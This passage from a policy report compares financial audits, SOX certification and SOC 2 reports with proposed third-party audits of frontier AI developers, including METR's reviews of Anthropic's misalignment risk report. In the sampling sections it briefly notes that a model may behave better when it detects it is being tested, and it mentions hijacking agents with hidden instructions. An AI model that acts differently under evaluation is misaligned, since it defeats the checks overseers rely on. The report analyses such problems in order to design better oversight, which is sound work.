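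Executives may also try to avoid learning about problems. One lawyer told the Los Angeles Times after the Scrushy verdict that "the 'I didn't know' defense is still alive and well". A developer might run fewer tests, or discourage staff from putting their worries in writing. The seventh statement makes it harder to plead ignorance, because officers have to evaluate the controls meant to ensure that bad news reaches them. But certification can't make up for evidence that nobody collected, so the framework or the law has to set the minimum list of tests.

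The draft rightly does not ask officers to certify that a model is safe, which should answer the objection that nobody can vouch for uncertain science. In the weapons trial described earlier, the gap between the groups was 4 points, against a limit of 10. An officer could sign a report that gave the scores, disclosed the small sample and explained why a written plan might not predict success in a laboratory. The certificate would not become false if a group later used the model to make a weapon, but it would have been false from the start if the developer had left out a second trial with a gap of 14 points.

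American courts already treat opinions in a similar way. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The fifth statement applies the same idea to risk. It would be hard to prove that the signing executive secretly believed the risk was higher, but much easier to prove that the report left out a biologist's written dissent.

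## Carrying out the external audit and reading its opinion

An executive who leaves a biologist's written dissent out of a safety report is unlikely to face a penalty unless an outsider reads the developer's files. An external auditor reads a public company's files every year. Most steps of a financial audit would also work for a safety disclosure, but the auditor's conclusion is much harder to copy.

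### The five steps of a financial audit

Suppose the software company has yearly revenue of $4.8 million, and its auditor keeps the $100,000 threshold for a material error.

The audit firm first decides whether to accept the client. It checks that it is independent, that its staff understand software contracts and that it has no strong reason to doubt the managers' honesty. It also has to ask the previous auditor about any disagreements with management. An AI auditor should also find out at this stage whether the developer will hand over unredacted test results, because withdrawing midway through an audit is much harder than declining the client.

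The audit team then assesses where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Auditors normally presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, so they examine the $1.2 million subscription far more closely than the office rent. The team also sets a lower threshold for individual accounts, perhaps $70,000, because several small errors could together exceed $100,000. In a safety audit, results just under a danger threshold would deserve the most attention.

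Next, the audit team tests the controls. If the monthly check on the subscription liability works, the team can rely on it and examine fewer contracts.

The fourth step is to test the figures directly. Suppose the auditor samples contracts that account for $480,000 of revenue and finds that the company recorded $6,000 too much. That is an error rate of 1.25%, which suggests an error of about $60,000 across all $4.8 million. Correcting the $6,000 would not be enough. The estimate is under the threshold, but another sample might have put it over, so the auditor would probably test more contracts or ask the company to find the cause.

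Before giving an opinion, the auditor looks at what has happened since the end of the year and gets a signed letter in which managers confirm that they have handed over all the relevant records. A partner from outside the team reviews the main judgements.

### How much the auditor's own tests may miss

No auditor checks everything, so the team plans for a small chance of missing a material error. It can use a simple formula:

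audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor approves them anyway.
- Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises in the first place, ignoring any controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too.

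Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5%. Complicated contracts are easy to get wrong, so it puts inherent risk at 0.8. It expects the controls to miss half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Dividing 0.05 by 0.8 × 0.5 gives a permitted detection risk of 0.125. The auditor therefore has to test enough contracts to have an 87.5% chance of finding a material error. If the controls turn out to be useless, control risk rises to 1 and the permitted detection risk falls to 0.0625, so the auditor has to test more contracts.

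The 5% is the chance, before the audit starts, that the auditor will approve materially wrong accounts. Once the auditor has approved the accounts, the chance that they are wrong is higher. In 100 such audits, a material error would get past the controls in 40, and the auditor would miss it in 5 of those. If the auditor never rejects correct accounts, it approves those 5 and the 60 with no material error, so 5 of the 65 approved accounts, or 7.7%, are wrong.

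The inputs are judgements, and many firms rate the risks as high, medium or low instead of using numbers. Multiplying the risks can make an audit look safer than it is, because one failure can make the next more likely. At WorldCom, the people who ordered the false entries could also override controls that might have caught those entries.

The audit risk formula works well for a claim such as "this report lists every dangerous-capability test we ran". Pressure to release the model makes inherent risk high, and an auditor who cannot test the controls should set control risk at 1. The auditor can then reduce detection risk by tracing more of the computing logs to the report.

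Claims about how a model behaves are harder to audit. A financial auditor can usually reduce detection risk by testing more contracts, but asking a model ten times as many questions doesn't help if the test is a poor measure of danger. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind barely reduce detection risk.

### How many clean results are enough

Suppose a control fails 5% of the time. The chance that 59 randomly chosen items all show no failure is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who checks 59 items and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion. If the auditor finds one failure, the sample has to grow to 93 items, with no further failures, to support the same conclusion.

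For low failure rates, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. To show that a model deletes users' files without permission less than once in 10,000 sessions, an auditor needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. A developer can run 30,000 trials of one model fairly quickly, though it could never release 30,000 comparable models. Checking the trials takes longer, about 5,000 hours if a person spends ten minutes on each transcript. If reviewers miss half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many trials.

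Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a model that handles 10 million sessions a day could delete files in almost 1,000 of them and still meet it.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor draws them from conditions like real use. Suppose a developer runs 300 prompts 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, the 30,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

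Sampling real sessions solves part of this problem, but most real sessions give a model no opportunity to do serious harm. If one session in 1,000 offers such an opportunity, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30. If the model behaves well in all 30, the auditor can conclude only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 10% of such situations. The auditor can create more artificial situations of this kind, but the model may then recognise that it is being tested.

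Random sampling is also the wrong way to test safeguards against deliberate misuse. An attacker keeps trying until something works, so a prompt that defeats the safeguards matters even if no ordinary user would ever type it. The auditor needs skilled people to search for such prompts, and if they find none, the auditor cannot express that result as a percentage.

### The four opinions

A financial auditor gives one of four opinions. The choice depends on whether the auditor has enough evidence and, if something is wrong, how much of the financial statements it affects.

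| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Possible example in a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | Enough evidence and no material error | The report states that 38 of 40 models passed testing before release, and the logs agree |
| Qualified | A material problem in one area, while the rest is sound | The virology score is wrong, but the other results hold up |
| Adverse | Material errors throughout | The report leaves out most of the failed tests |
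| Disclaimer | Too little evidence to give any opinion | The developer refuses to show the auditor its results log |

Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion if it affects only one area.

Investors in listed companies rarely see a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, because the SEC generally refuses to accept accounts that carry one. The company usually corrects the error or finds the missing evidence first. An auditor's main power is therefore the threat to withhold a clean opinion. That threat would be weaker under an AI law that only required developers to publish the auditor's opinion, since a developer could publish an adverse one and carry on.

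A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from a mistake or from fraud. US standards don't define reasonable assurance as a percentage, and the 5% in the formula is a convention. The auditor has to warn readers of substantial doubt about whether the company can survive the next year, but the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that it will. A clean opinion can also be wrong, as it was for Enron's accounts for 2000, because forged documents and collusion can deceive a competent auditor and because auditors can do poor work.

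Readers could easily think an AI audit covers more than it does. A headline writer might turn "the developer followed its framework" into "auditors find model safe", so the first page of the report should state whether the auditor examined the developer's compliance with its framework or the model's safety.

### The audits in Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether large frontier developers comply with their own frameworks, so the audit cannot usefully begin before January 1, 2028, when the state starts to require those frameworks. The audit is broadly similar to the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act. In both, outside auditors examine unpublished records and report on compliance and controls, the lead auditor signs the report, and the public gets a redacted version.

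The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would add a separate adequacy assessment for the largest developers, who would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| Who does it | A competent third party | An IVO with a federal licence |
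| When the developer must first hire one | Within a year of the law's passage, or 90 days after reaching the threshold if later | Within a year of the first licence for an IVO with capacity, or 90 days after reaching the threshold if later |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Main question | Has the developer "substantially complied" with its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
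| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |
| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, but Commerce can review the redactions |

The revenue threshold for the compliance audit is a tenth of the one in Illinois and is measured over three years instead of one. The audit requirement would therefore apply to a heavily funded laboratory that has barely started selling anything.

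Both kinds of assessor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. In a compliance audit, though, the developer could forbid the auditor to copy documents or even take notes. Some material may be dangerous enough to justify this, but financial auditors have to keep detailed working papers so that others can check their work. A developer should at least have to preserve the evidence the auditor saw and record which files the auditor opened. The bill is also unclear about whether the Commerce Department would see the full compliance report. One clause gives the department only a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send it the full text.

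The compliance auditor could reach a fairly firm conclusion if the framework is specific, but the bill does not define "substantially". For the developer that released two of its 40 models before testing them, one auditor might find substantial compliance and list the two exceptions as deviations. Another might regard testing before release as the most important promise in the framework and report a failure. The auditor would also have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, much as in an audit under section 404(b).

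An IVO could reach a more useful conclusion, whether the safeguards are adequate, but would have less agreed guidance for doing so. Its report would have to identify any "material weakness", a term the bill borrows from accounting without defining, and describe any limits on the IVO's access. The developer would then have 14 days to reply with the actions it has taken "or intends to take", and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.

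An IVO could therefore give a favorable opinion that relies partly on promises. A financial auditor would not give a clean opinion on wrong accounts just because managers intend to correct them later. The bill does let the Commerce Department order a further assessment to check whether the developer kept its promises, and doing so routinely would be sensible.

None of this is in force. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance. If it lapses in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They may also face competing drafts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared with Congress a variation that was stronger in some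 ways, weaker in others, and would have overridden significant parts of state law.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Two auditors could both report that a developer followed its framework, one after spending a week reading documents the developer chose and the other after spending months examining its internal systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence each report deserves.

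- AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less trust in the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company. The paper treats this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
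- AAL-3 reduces the auditor's reliance on the company further and widens the range of systems and procedures it examines.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any material deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. AAL-4 is also more ambitious than any financial audit, since an audit that provides reasonable assurance can still miss a well-hidden fraud. A developer that falls short of AAL-4 may therefore still be audited as thoroughly as a bank.

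The levels also differ from reasonable and limited assurance in what they cover. A quarterly review and an annual audit give different amounts of confidence about the same kind of accounts, while a move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 changes both the amount of confidence and the subject, from one system to the whole company. An audit report would need to state the confidence and the subject separately, because a reader who sees only "AAL-2" might assume that the auditor had tested every model to that standard.

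### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what an auditor might have to assess. In one section, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own model, so an auditor should not count its review as outside evidence.

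In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". In accounting terms, they read the full draft accounts, including pages the public would not see, but did not examine the ledger.

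Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

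This is very different from a clean opinion. If an auditor thought a company's profit figure was probably right, but that its accounting could not have revealed a much worse one, the auditor would have too little evidence to approve the accounts. The closest equivalent might be a disclaimer of opinion with a personal view attached. Even that comparison is generous to the review, because auditors normally try to test the records before issuing a disclaimer. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the review would probably fall short of AAL-1.

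It was still more useful than a one-line clean opinion on the words "risk is low", which would have hidden that the conclusion might be temporary. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion applies only until Anthropic builds a more capable model.

Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after its comments. But if a developer can block publication, readers can't tell how many unfavorable reviews it has blocked. METR expected different terms for later work, after Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators.

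In November, METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section of the same report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to manage the risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold matters more to an auditor than a general difference of opinion about risk, because crossing a threshold can change what a developer's framework requires it to do. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not prove that better access led to METR's sharper finding.

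Readers could check little of the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

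Financial auditors publish even less of their evidence. Investors accept this because they know which accounting standards apply and because the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's files. Readers of METR's assessment had neither protection. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

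### Yearly opinions on systems that change every week

An AI model may be out of date by the time the auditor signs the opinion, whereas a company's revenue for last year changes only if somebody finds an error. METR published its November review 113 days after the July date it covered. A developer can also change a model's safeguards or give it new tools without replacing the model, and either change could make a careful conclusion misleading.

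The simplest remedy is for an opinion to state exactly what it covers and when. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does this for a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, giving an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. With those dates, someone reading it in December is unlikely to mistake it for a description of the companies' current agents, but they still have to work out what has changed.

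Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions on which they depend and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model's safeguards are adequate as long as the model cannot run programs for more than an hour without human approval. If the developer raises the limit to three days, the conclusion stops applying until someone repeats the relevant tests. Automated monitoring could detect such a change within minutes.

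Setting conditions under which a finding lapses works for changes that the auditor anticipates. It is much harder to write a condition for a way around the safeguards that nobody has discovered yet. Developers would also have a reason to ask for loose conditions, because a lapse would embarrass them. If findings lapsed every week, readers might start to ignore the notices.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining three audit schedules. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing subjects such as governance and safety culture in depth, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use continuous automated checks for things that change daily.

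A check before each release can be quick, but it covers less than a full audit. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to judge its effect on AI research. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to establish whether the model was aligned. Anthropic could also edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Such a check could show that a new model is much more capable than the last one and that an earlier audit opinion needs another look, but it could not replace that opinion.

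The FRONTIER Act would set deadlines for some of these updates. An IVO would have seven days to report that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, and the developer would have another seven to describe its response. The IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

These deadlines are short, but they start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that hasn't noticed a change has no deadline to meet. The bill requires ongoing assessment and gives the IVO access to the developer's systems on request, but it does not require the developer to notify the IVO before changing a model or its safeguards. Adding that duty would take little work, because the developer's existing release system could send the notice automatically.

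## Using SOC 2 reports as a ready-made format

Cloud software also changes between audits, and accountants have reported on it for more than a decade in SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports. In each report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over the systems its customers depend on.

Suppose the customer with the $1.2 million subscription is a hospital, which will keep patient records on the software company's servers. The hospital wants to know that the records are safe. The software company can't let every customer send inspectors, so it pays one accounting firm to examine its controls and shows the report to any customer who asks. AI developers have a similar problem with regulators and business customers, who want to see evidence the developers can't make public.

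### From payroll firms to cloud software

A company that hires a payroll firm still has to report its wage costs correctly, so its auditor needs evidence that the payroll firm's figures are right. In 1992 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, issued a standard, SAS 70, that let one auditor examine the payroll firm and share the findings with the auditors of all its clients. Cloud companies later began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of good security, which the standard did not cover. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report.

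| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that affect customers' accounts | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Same as SOC 2 |
| Readers | Customers and their auditors | Customers, partners, regulators and others who understand the system | Anyone |
| Details of the auditor's tests | Yes, in a Type 2 report | Yes, in a Type 2 report | No |

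AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines the five SOC 2 categories. Processing integrity means that a system's work is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, as when a payroll system pays everyone the right amount on the right day. A company can choose which categories the auditor examines.

### The parts of a report

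- **Description:** managers describe the system, their promises to customers and the controls meant to keep those promises.
- **Assertion:** managers state in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria.
- **Criteria:** the auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's list. One criterion is that only authorised people can enter data centres.
- **Tests and results:** the auditor lists the controls, how it tested them and each failure it found, called an exception.
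- **Opinion:** the auditor gives a conclusion on the description and the controls.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, without testing whether they work. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. Type 2 suits AI better than the year-end assessment under section 404.

A SOC 2 report can leave out subcontractors. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that if the software company rents its servers from a cloud provider, managers may include the provider's controls or "carve out" the provider. If they carve it out, the hospital would also need the cloud provider's own report.

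The customer is also responsible for some controls. The hospital may have to tell the software company when a nurse leaves. If it forgets, the former nurse could keep reading patient records even though every control in the report worked.

### Reading a report for its gaps

The hospital should read the auditor's opinion first. The words "except for" usually signal a qualified opinion, and the paragraph before them explains what went wrong. No regulator screens SOC 2 reports the way the SEC screens accounts, so a customer may well receive one with a qualified opinion.

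Next, the hospital should compare the system's name, the dates and the categories in the report with what it is buying. The report may cover the company's billing software and omit the new product that will hold the patient records. If the period it covers ended in March, then by December the report leaves out the last nine months. Companies often cover such a gap with a letter in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked that claim.

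The exceptions take longer to interpret. Suppose the company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day. The auditor checks 25 of several hundred departures and finds two accounts still open, one of them for 40 days. The sample's failure rate is 8%, but with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. The auditor may still give a clean opinion if another control limits the damage. For example, logging in might require a company laptop, and both people had returned theirs. The hospital should read that explanation and decide whether it is good enough for patient records.

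### Features worth copying for AI

Because access to SOC 2 reports is restricted, an auditor can describe controls in detail without revealing them to attackers. A SOC 3 report gives the public the auditor's conclusion without that detail. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split for AI audits, with full reports for boards, executives and some regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for outsiders.

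An AI version should change two things. Business customers don't need to know how close a model came to designing a pathogen, so they should get less detail than regulators. The public should get more than a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the list of exceptions. Someone reading the software company's SOC 3 report would not learn about the account that stayed open for 40 days.

SOC 2 also works without a common unit such as money. The auditor tests each control separately, counts the failures and judges whether the company kept its promises. This doesn't require combining different kinds of failure, such as an account left open and an hour of lost service, into one total.

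### Companies set their own targets

Many of the AICPA's criteria require controls to be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 report, those objectives come largely from the company's promises to customers. The availability category sets no minimum level of service. A company that promises to be online 99.9% of the time can be down for about nine hours a year, and one that promises 90% can be down for more than 36 days, yet both can get a clean opinion. An AI developer with a weak safety framework would likewise find it easier to get a clean opinion.

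The company also picks the system, the categories and the auditor. The AICPA does not let accountants use its criteria to give limited assurance, so a company can't save money by asking for a lower level of assurance. It can still narrow the scope or hire a cheaper firm.

Many customers never notice a bad report because they treat any report as a pass. A SOC 2 report can decide whether a company wins a contract, so a salesperson needs one quickly, and the buyer's staff may only record that it exists. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver calls the result a "checkbox exercise" in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. Nexurion points out that SOC 2 has no official certificate, badge or public registry. Because there is no registry and access to the reports is restricted, outsiders also can't estimate how many are bad.

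### The Delve allegations

The best-documented recent case is Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance work. In January 2026 it told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). Two months later, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company sold fake compliance by fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms approved those conclusions without real checks.

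The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, that found conclusions had been written in advance. It also reports that some customers paid $6,000 to $15,000 for a package covering SOC 2 and other standards. At $200 an hour, $10,000 would buy 50 hours of work, which is very little for a Type 2 examination and the rest of the package. Delve has since left Y Combinator, which had invested in it.

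Delve disputes aspects of the claims, according to Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog. Oliver had not verified them when he wrote. Draft wording alone would be weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors use templates. A finished result for a test nobody had run would be much stronger evidence. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, sees a wider gap between the claims in such reports and what happens inside companies, but one disputed case can't show how wide that gap is.

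Even so, the alleged method would work just as well on an AI developer's report. Software can reasonably collect test logs and access records, but the auditor has to choose the samples, run some tests itself and write the conclusions. A reader can't tell from a well-written report whether the auditor did this work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may face the legal consequences themselves, so they have good reason to ask the audit firm what it did.

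### What AI developers' reports cover now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already offer business customers SOC 2 reports on some of their services. OpenAI's has covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Such a report can help a bank decide whether to send a developer its documents, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The reference site State of AI puts model safety entirely outside SOC 2's scope. It also cites the audit firm Linford & Co, which holds that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output.

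The word "entirely" may be slightly too strong. The AICPA counts public statements among a company's commitments, so an auditor could perhaps test a published safety promise. But the promise would have to be made to customers and concern how the system performs, and much of a frontier AI framework is addressed to regulators and the public.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria. Its October draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The revised criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. In November the AICPA also asked for comments on proposed updates to its criteria for system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed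 Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The new topics that Umesh lists don't include testing for dangerous capabilities. Under the current rules, points of focus are also only guidance, and an auditor doesn't have to assess each one. Anyone who wants the criteria to cover dangerous capabilities has until January 15, 2027 to send the AICPA a comment.

### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to Desai, whose firm sells such work, the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, and testers re-examine the agent every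 quarter.

Having an accountant examine the controls while technical testers try to make the agent misbehave covers one of SOC 2's main gaps. KPMG (2026) put an agent product called aIQ Capture through more than 900 tests, including attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. Schellman, Desai's firm, lists guardrails against cyber exploitation and threats to national security among the standard's requirements.

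Quarterly retesting clearly improves on a yearly opinion. If a company changes its agent at a random point in the quarter, customers will use the changed version for about six weeks, on average, before the next test. That may be acceptable for a customer-service agent, but it is far too long for a frontier model with a new dangerous ability. The developer should test such a model before release.

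Narrow scope is still a problem. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four firm to earn AIUC-1 certification, but the certificate covers one product. The cybersecurity specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor.

AIUC has several roles too. Zeltser writes that it publishes a standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests. Its founders include people from Anthropic and METR, and one of Anthropic's co-founders is an investor, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. The founders' experience probably makes the tests better, but it would be an obvious conflict of interest if AIUC tested Anthropic's models.

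### A Type 2 report on pre-release testing

A developer could commission a report in the SOC 2 format on its claim that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. This might not strictly be a SOC 2 report, because internal testing isn't a service to customers. But the AICPA lets accountants apply the same criteria to other systems, and since 2020 it has had a related examination for systems that make goods. The processing integrity criteria fit best, since the developer is claiming that its testing is complete, accurate and authorised.

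Suppose the report covers all of 2027 for the developer with 40 releases in the earlier example. The description would explain how staff choose, run and record tests, and would quote the framework's promise to test "every model before release". It would also state that the report excludes models used only by employees and the internal controls of outside evaluators. Customers who retrain a model on their own data would have to test the result themselves. The chief executive and the head of safety would sign the assertion.

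| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The release system blocks models without a signed test record | Compare all 40 releases with their records; try to release a dummy model on three unannounced dates | All three attempts blocked; two exceptions, where engineers used the emergency override and finished testing a week later |
| Someone outside the testing team compares results with the framework | Repeat the comparison for 15 releases | One exception, an unsigned checklist with complete results |
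| Testers cannot delete results | Try to delete an entry from a tester's account | No exceptions |
| The tested and released weights match | Recalculate the digital fingerprints for all 40 releases | No exceptions |

The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion because the developer broke its promise twice. The unsigned checklist would appear in the results but not in the opinion. Regulators would get the full report, and the public would get the opinion and all three exceptions.

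The developer could then rewrite its framework to allow emergency releases as long as testing finishes within seven days. If engineers did the same thing in 2028, the auditor would find no exception and could give a clean opinion. The public version should therefore print each promise next to the auditor's conclusion and mark any promise the developer has weakened since the last report.

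## Choosing who hires and pays the auditor

Under most current proposals, the developer would choose its own auditor, and a developer that has weakened a promise won't want an auditor who points this out. Public companies also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that Sarbanes-Oxley restricted but did not end.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Suppose the software company pays its auditor $200,000 a year. The chief executive wants to record the whole $1.2 million subscription in October, but the auditor insists on $300,000. The company may hire another auditor next year if this one keeps insisting, whereas an auditor that accepts the $1.2 million keeps the fee and will probably suffer only if the accounts are later found to be wrong.

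An audit firm with many clients has good reason to resist pressure from any one of them, because its reputation is worth more than any single fee. That incentive was not enough at Arthur Andersen. Enron's fees for 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the client. A dispute over Enron's accounts would have put Andersen's consulting fees at risk as well as its audit fee.

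The act has four main rules on this conflict:

- Section 201 bars audit firms from selling eight kinds of service to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of accounting systems. An auditor who did such work could end up checking it.
- Section 203 makes the lead partner and the reviewing partner hand over to colleagues after five years.
- Section 206 sets a cooling-off period. A firm cannot audit a company if one of its top executives or finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
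- Section 301 makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Its members can't take consulting fees from the company.

It is unclear how much the consulting ban achieved. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied financially distressed companies before the act and found that auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

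Under the act, the company still pays its auditor, so the main conflict of interest remains. The act also lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. KPMG and its predecessors audited General Electric for more than a century. Congress ordered a study of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but the Government Accountability Office advised against rushing into it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea after the House voted against it in 2013. Since 2016, the EU has required large companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years.

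An AI law could copy all four rules, but a strict cooling-off period could leave some developers with nobody qualified to audit them. Few people can judge a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, and many of them move between developers and evaluators. A milder rule could let a former employee join an audit team but not lead it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one.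 The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, well above the usual price.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditors.

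Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would achieve without the higher fee or the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI auditor can rerun a virology test in much the same way, but has nothing comparable to measure when a developer states that catastrophic risk is low.

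Gujarat's regulator could also punish the worst polluters, which gave plants a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's internal systems, whereas a pollution auditor can learn a new plant quickly. A regulator could adapt the method by picking auditors at random from a qualified shortlist and keeping each one for about three years.

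### Developer-paid auditors and competing verifiers

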